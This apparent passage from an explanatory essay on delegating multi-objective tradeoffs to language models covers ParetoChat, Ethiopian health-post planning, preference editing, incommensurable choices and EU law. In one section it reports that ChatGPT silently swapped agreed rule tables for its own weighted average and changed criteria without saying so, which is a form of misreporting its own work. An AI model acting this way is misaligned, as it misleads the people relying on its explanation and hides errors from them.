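| 2 | Diminishing returns | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 3 | Diminishing returns | 3.3% | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| 4 | Diminishing returns | 3.4% | 1.2% | 2.5% |

ParetoChat did about as well as the other methods when the hidden values were a weighted sum of two objectives, but it did worst in every case with diminishing returns. With ParetoChat, the simulated user looked at only 5 to 7 solutions, compared with 9 to 25 with the other methods, largely because those methods can return several at once. When Ceyhan told the simulated user to keep going for at least 15 rounds, the user saw about 11 solutions. With three objectives and a weighted sum, the shortfall fell from 4.2% to 1.7%, close to the reference-point method's 1.6%. With four objectives, it fell from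 6.5% to 3.6%. These longer sessions took about 11 minutes of computing time.

The tests are better evidence of how well the methods search than of how well the tool interprets people's requests. Gemini both wrote and interpreted the test requests, so their wording may have been unusually easy for the tool to follow. ParetoChat also has no procedure for groups, so the councillors would have to agree on a request before typing it.

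### Advice on where to put health posts

Written advice becomes harder to use when it comes from many people and affects whole regions. Ethiopia's Ministry of Health is upgrading rural health posts to offer services such as childbirth care, but it can afford only some upgrades. *Health Facility Location in Ethiopia*, which grew out of work with the ministry, presents a method that combines two goals, placing more people within a two-hour walk of an upgraded post and following planners' advice. A program can count the people within walking distance, but the advice is written in sentences.

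A greedy algorithm first chooses the sites that reach the most people. Gemini 2.5 Flash then reads the advice and moves one or two upgrades between districts. The program picks the best sites within the new district totals and calculates how coverage has changed. The model writes notes on what to improve, and the cycle repeats.

The coverage guarantee comes from checking some of the placements. Suppose the best site in the districts the model favours would reach 4,000 more people, and the best site anywhere would reach 10,000. If *β* is 0.5, the favoured site must reach at least half that many, or 5,000, so the program rejects it. The share of placements checked this way is *α*. With 20 upgrades and *α* = 0.25, the program checks five, and the guarantee is 1 − *e*<sup>−0.125</sup>, or about 12% of the best achievable coverage. With *α* = 0.5 and *β* = 1, it is about 39%.

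The researchers tested the method on population data from the Afar, Somali and Benishangul-Gumuz regions. In all three, coverage fell as the plans followed the advice more closely. When the model wrote notes between rounds, the plans followed the advice more closely than when it received only figures, but coverage was slightly lower. Both versions met the guarantee, but this comparison used *α* = 0, where the guaranteed share is zero, so any plan would pass. In a separate experiment, raising *α* generally increased coverage and made the plans follow the advice less closely.

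Gemini 2.5 Pro, rather than Ethiopian experts, wrote the advice in these tests. It produced 20 sentences in the voices of four experts, with deliberate contradictions, and also wrote the program that scored how well each plan followed the advice. The results show that a model can move a plan toward written advice as a related model interprets it, but they don't show that real planners would recognize their wishes in the plan.

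Combining the experts' advice is also a scalarization. The study's formula adds up the scores for each sentence, so an expert who wrote ten sentences could count for twice as much as one who wrote five. Each imaginary expert wrote five sentences, but real experts would write different amounts, and the ministry would have to decide how much weight to give each one.

The researchers defend the lower coverage by saying that advisers may know things the count leaves out, for example that people in a less populated district are in worse health. If so, the people who lose a nearby health post should be able to learn the reason. The model's notes could help, because they can link a move to a particular piece of advice. In one note, the model proposed giving a district a third facility because an adviser wanted at least three in every zone.

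### Running the formula and explaining the result

Once the settings are agreed, the model should not run the formula from memory. In the car test, Bohanec and colleagues built rule tables with ChatGPT and expected it to use them, but its explanation of the results showed that it had used only three. For the rest, it had turned the ratings into numbers from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent), averaged the three main branches with weights of 0.4 for cost, 0.4 for capability and 0.2 for responsibility, and rounded the result.

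The responsibility branch covers safety and sustainability. A buyer could write a rule that rejects any car rated poor on it. Under ChatGPT's formula, a car rated excellent on cost and capability but poor on responsibility scores

0.4 × 4 + 0.4 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.4,

which rounds to "good". In another session, ChatGPT showed a weighted sum whose terms add up to 3.2 but gave the total as 3.15. Bohanec and colleagues report that models often change the criteria, scales or rules between prompts without saying so.

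Experts in the method found the switch by reading the explanation closely. A buyer who saw a sensible ranking and a fluent explanation would have had little reason to look further. Bohanec and colleagues recommend using a model to draft the tree of criteria, then moving the tree into DEXiWin, software that stores the rules and applies them the same way each time. The models couldn't write DEXiWin's file format even when shown an example. They could write an intermediate format once the researchers gave them a formal description of it, and a script then converted the file.

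A program can catch some of a model's mistakes without human help. In the Ethiopian study, the model sometimes gave a district fewer upgrades than the required minimum, so the program let it try again.

### Letting people correct the weights

People often find out what they want only when they see a result they dislike. A program can infer weights from their choices, but those weights are hard to correct as a bare list of numbers. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) puts the inferences into words that people can edit.

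A model first lists reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, then condenses them into ten named dimensions, such as privacy for moral dilemmas or emotional depth for films. A program then uses 20 of a person's choices to estimate how much each dimension matters to them. Two groups saw three inferences after every choice and could edit them. One group could confirm or remove each inference, and the other could move it along a five-step scale from "skip" to "love". A third group saw no inferences.

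In the experiments, 450 people judged moral dilemmas and 449 chose films. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to the accuracy of predicting a person's choice from their other choices. The gains from editing are in addition to those from the named dimensions.

| Feature | Dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions instead of random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Confirming or removing inferences | +4.5 | −0.7 |
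| Moving inferences along a scale | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Editing improved predictions in three of the four cases. It helped most when the program had seen only a few choices, which would suit a council that rarely decides on clinics. But people preferred the profile that included their edits in all four cases, including the one where they confirmed or removed inferences about films and the predictions got no better. So a councillor may approve a description of their priorities even when the weights are wrong. It would be safer to also test whether the weights predict the councillor's choices between a few new pairs of plans.

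## When is it defensible to leave a tradeoff to a model?

Writing a formula takes work, even with a model's help, and some decisions don't justify the effort. For other decisions, a formula would leave out most of what matters. A council or a family can therefore have good reasons to describe its options to a model and accept the answer.

### What a formula does badly

Suppose 300 residents write to the council about the clinics, and a few mention that South has no doctor, which the planners' scores don't reflect. A model can read all the letters and may take this into account, but a weighted sum can't use a letter until somebody turns it into a score.

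Leaving a tradeoff to a model can be defensible when there is no time to put numbers on the objectives. An official with ten minutes to decide which of two roads to clear of snow first can't survey residents about how they weigh late school buses against late deliveries. The numbers may also be unnecessary when mistakes cost little. Suppose a model picks the worse of two flights one time in five, and each mistake costs a family €40. Leaving the choice to the model costs them €8 per booking on average, while building a formula would take them an evening.

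A formula can also look more exact than it is. At equal weights, A beats B by 5.5 to 5. If each of the planners' ratings could be a point too high or too low, A's true total could be from 4.5 to 6.5 and B's from 4 to 6, so a half-point lead means little. The philosopher Kangyu Wang gives the example of self-driving cars. Their planning software typically combines safety, comfort, progress and energy use in a weighted sum, and engineers set the weights through test scenarios. Nobody claims that these weights reflect a defensible view of how to share out risk on the road.

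But asking a model only removes the numbers that would have shown how close the plans were, without improving the planners' ratings.

### Who answers to South?

If a model picks A, nobody in South can see how much weight it gave them. Asking the model for its weights or its reasons may not help, because neither is a reliable guide to how it chooses.

When two plans are close, the model's choice may depend on the order in which they are listed. That makes the choice an undisclosed lottery, and a clerk who knows about the effect can rig it by reordering the list. A public coin toss would at least give each district a known chance.

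Residents of South can ask a councillor who votes for A to explain the vote, and can vote against that councillor at the next election, but they can't do either with a model. The council remains responsible if it adopts the model's choice, but councillors can't defend that choice if they don't know how much weight the model gave South.

### Choices with no best option

Some philosophers argue that certain tradeoffs have no answer for a calculation to find, however good the data. A classic example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying at home to care for his elderly mother. As Wang sets it out, the argument has three premises:

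1. Even with perfect forecasts of what each choice would achieve, the student would find neither option better.
2. If the options were exactly equal, any improvement to one would make it the better one.
3. A small improvement, such as a slightly more useful role in the fighting, would not settle the choice.

So neither option is better, and they are not equal either. Wang calls such options incommensurable. The councillor who still couldn't choose after a small improvement to plan A is in the same position as the student.

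A choice can involve conflicting objectives without being hard in this sense. If one plan gives North 9 points and South 4.9, and another gives each district 5, neither plan dominates the other, but few people would take four points from North to give South a tenth of a point. A hard choice can also be unimportant, as in Wang's other example, a choice between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona.

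A weighted sum can't represent a hard choice. Dominance screening can't identify one either, because it keeps both plans whether the choice between them is easy, tied or hard.

A language model can at least write that a choice is hard. Wang gives this little weight, because the model is predicting text and has no objectives of its own to trade off. Records of what people chose don't help much in training a model to recognize hard choices, because they don't show whether someone had a preference, picked arbitrarily, or formed a preference by thinking it over.

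The council also can't easily tell from the model's answers that a choice is hard. Suppose plans A and B are tied, the model picks each equally often, and each extra point of benefit A gives North adds 0.5 to the log odds of the model picking A. Raising that benefit by 0.1 adds 0.05 to the log odds, which moves A's share from 50% to about 51%. The council would need roughly 25,000 answers to each version of the question to reliably distinguish that shift from no change.

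Some philosophers reply that, of any two options, either one is better or they are equal, and that people can't always tell which. Wang rejects this and describes it as a minority position. Even if these philosophers are right, a council that lacks the deciding evidence shouldn't treat a half-point lead as proof that one option is better. Utilitarians and people who rank their principles in strict order can also resist the argument, because their theories are supposed to settle every choice.

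A more practical reply is that people have long let ordinary software make choices for them without expecting it to recognize which ones are hard. Wang accepts this but points out that AI systems often do more general work with less direct supervision.

Wang also sketches a fix in which the program holds several defensible sets of weights instead of one, and names a winner only if the same option wins under all of them. Suppose the council considers any weight for North from 0.4 to 0.6 defensible. A's lead over B is 7*w* − 3, which is −0.2 at 0.4 and 1.2 at 0.6, so the program reports a hard choice. Raising A's benefit to North to 9.1 doesn't change this result, because A wins at every allowed weight only if that benefit rises above 9.5. Pan and colleagues use the same calculation to test whether stated goals support a winner.

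But the limits of the range now have to be as precise as the single weight was. If the council raises the lowest defensible weight from 0.42 to 0.43, the verdict changes from "hard" to "A".

Somebody still has to make the choice after the program has flagged it. The program can hand it to a person, as the philosopher Ruth Chang recommends, though that would not work for a car that has to brake at once. It can pick at random, which seems fine for a holiday but wrong for Sartre's student. People can also deliberate until they come to prefer one option. If councillors decide after a long debate that the district without a doctor comes first, they have committed to that priority, and residents can hold them to it next year. Wang argues that no known AI system can revise its own aims as people do, and that building one could be dangerous.

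### Accurate but without authority

Suppose a model could predict every resident's preferences perfectly. If 60% of residents live in North, the rest live in South, and those in North want what is best for North, a model that follows the most common view will favour North every time. South's residents could object that they had no say, even if the model predicted their preferences correctly. An election might favour North too, but it would give them a chance to argue their case first and change some minds.

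For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans about who should receive a donated kidney. Four changed an opinion during the conversation, and six were unsure of some of their judgments. A model trained only on first answers would reproduce opinions that some people were about to drop. Half of the participants also used thresholds or other rules that a plain weighted sum can't represent. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system can match people's judgments without matching the process behind them, and that matching the process may matter more.

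Of the 20 participants, 13 thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, and 17 wanted cautious use with significant human oversight. The sample is small and shows what people would accept, not what gives a procedure authority. Keswani and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which kidney specialists put patients' health first and preferred to leave the social questions to policymakers. Those doctors evidently did not think their medical expertise entitled them to settle everything. Another study cited in the paper found that ethicists, health professionals and the general public favoured different allocation policies, so "people's average judgment" depends on which people one asks.

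A council can delegate some of its authority by voting to adopt a formula or to follow a model's choices. With a formula, councillors can read the weights before they vote and work out which district gains. With a model, they would be approving weights they haven't seen, and the supplier could change those weights later by updating the model.

Published weights give people something specific to challenge, as the Lung Transplant Foundation did. But a published formula can hide value judgments too. The weights in the lung score did not reveal the problem with blood types, and the five-year limit in Britain's liver score looks like a technical detail until someone calculates its effect on a 25-year-old. Many people can't do that calculation, and Keswani and colleagues note that explanations of algorithms are often hard to understand without technical training.

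Publishing a formula still helps, because just one person who can use a spreadsheet can rerun it with a different limit and show everyone else the result. Critics can also test a model, but they need hundreds or thousands of questions to estimate its weights, and the estimate applies only to one version of the model and one prompt.

### What the law requires

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 25 May 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorizes or that the person has explicitly agreed to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their view, contest the decision and demand that a human step in. If the decision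 uses health data, the organization needs explicit consent or a substantial public interest set out in law.

A human signature is not always enough to avoid Article 22, even though the article covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

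The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22. EDRi (2026), a digital rights group, objects that the article would stop being a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early draft from the member states appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that the member states agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026, but that negotiations can't start until the European Parliament settles its own position, which it expects to do in February. As of December 2026, the existing Article 22 therefore still applies.

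Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation. A person can ask for one if an organization uses the output of a high-risk AI system to make a decision that significantly affects them in a way they believe harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization must explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision, even if a human made the final choice.

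The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the act, which include employment, education and access to essential services. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make older systems comply.

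The delay did not affect the right to an explanation in Article 86. According to the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the right has applied since 2 August 2026, as has every provision without its own date. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before then. The right also covers only the uses listed in Annex III, which include the triage of emergency patients. A ranking tool that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device would not be covered.

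A hospital might try to meet this duty by passing on the model's own explanation, which could be fluent but wrong. If it used a published score, it could list the points each patient received. The choice between clinic plans A and B probably falls outside both provisions, because it is not a decision about a particular person. Unless another law requires it, the council could choose whether to offer South's residents an explanation and an appeal.

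### A test for delegation

These arguments suggest six questions to ask before leaving a tradeoff to a model. The table applies them to a household choosing a flight, a city shortlisting public projects, and a hospital ranking patients for a scarce treatment.

| Question | Flights | Public projects | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| What could someone lose? | Some money, or a night's sleep | A facility their neighbourhood needs | Their life |
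| Can anyone undo the choice? | Often, for a fee | Until the final vote | Usually not |
| Do those affected agree on the weights? | They can ask one another | Often not | No |
| Can a program check limits and dominance? | Yes | Yes, for whole selections | Only for measured facts |
| Does the answer survive reordering? | Easy to test | Takes several shuffles | Testable, but not sufficient |
| Can the losers appeal? | They can just object | Only if the city sets up a process | Only if they can do so in time |

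The answers shouldn't be combined into a weighted sum, because a very stable ranking doesn't make up for having no way to appeal the decision. Stakes and reversibility come first, and if a mistake would do little harm and be easy to undo, the other questions matter much less. Otherwise, before anyone relies on the model's choice, a program should check that it stays within the limits and that no other option dominates it, since these checks take almost no effort.

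Testing whether a model's choice is stable takes more than two trials. A model that chose between two options by coin toss would give the same answer in two trials half the time, but in four trials only an eighth of the time. If the answers differ, a person should decide. Even if they agree, the model may be applying a rule that nobody would accept, such as always passing over the older patient.

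Disagreement about weights is harder to deal with. Someone with the authority to settle them has to do so before a program can apply them. There is then little reason to leave the tradeoff to the model, although it can still help read documents and look up facts.

The family can usually leave the choice of flight to a model. A search filter can remove any flight that costs too much or lands too late. The family should tell the model roughly how many euros a shorter journey is worth to them, because models can put a high value on extras that nobody asked for. They can then ask a few times with the list in different orders, and compare the flights themselves if the answers differ. If a bad choice would mostly affect one person, such as a grandfather who can't walk far between gates, he can say so before anyone pays.

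The city can delegate part of its task to a model. Suppose it receives 60 proposals and wants a shortlist of 20 for residents to vote on. Keeping a weak proposal wastes a little of the voters' time, but dropping a good one ends its chances, perhaps without anyone noticing. So it is safer to let the model nominate proposals than reject them. The city could run the model four times, shuffling the proposals each time, and keep every proposal that makes the top 20 at least once, even if the shortlist grows to 27. If a good proposal has a 70% chance of making the top 20 in each run, and the runs are independent, it will miss all four less than 1% of the time (0.3<sup>4</sup>). But a badly written proposal may fail every time for the same reason, so the city should publish the rejected proposals and let the people who submitted them ask a person to reconsider.

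Because the city can fund several projects at once, a program should look for dominance between whole selections rather than single projects. A playground that costs €40,000 and pleases 50 voters dominates one that costs €45,000 and pleases 45, but the city might be able to afford both. Residents or their representatives should also decide how to share the money between neighbourhoods, for example by reserving three places on the shortlist for each.

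A hospital should not let a model rank patients for a donated organ by direct judgment. The loss to a patient who is passed over can't be undone, people disagree deeply about how much age or past drinking should count, and the organ lasts only hours, which leaves no time for an appeal. With direct judgment, patients and doctors have nothing to challenge until the model has produced the ranking. A published score lets them object earlier, by challenging the weights when officials propose them, correcting an error in a patient's record, or asking a review board for extra points.

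The model can still help the hospital by finding a missing test result in a long medical record or estimating how long a patient would survive with a transplant. Doctors can check such estimates against what happens to other patients. Officials could specify a lottery in advance for cases where they aren't prepared to defend choosing between two patients by score. Wang notes that choosing at random is fast, cheap and perhaps fairer, but not always appropriate.

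An emergency with no agreed rule is a harder case. After an earthquake, a single medic with 40 casualties may have only judgment and a phone. It is then fair to compare a model's advice with the exhausted medic's own guess, and the model might do better. Even so, the medic would make the decision, and the health service could write a rule before the next earthquake.
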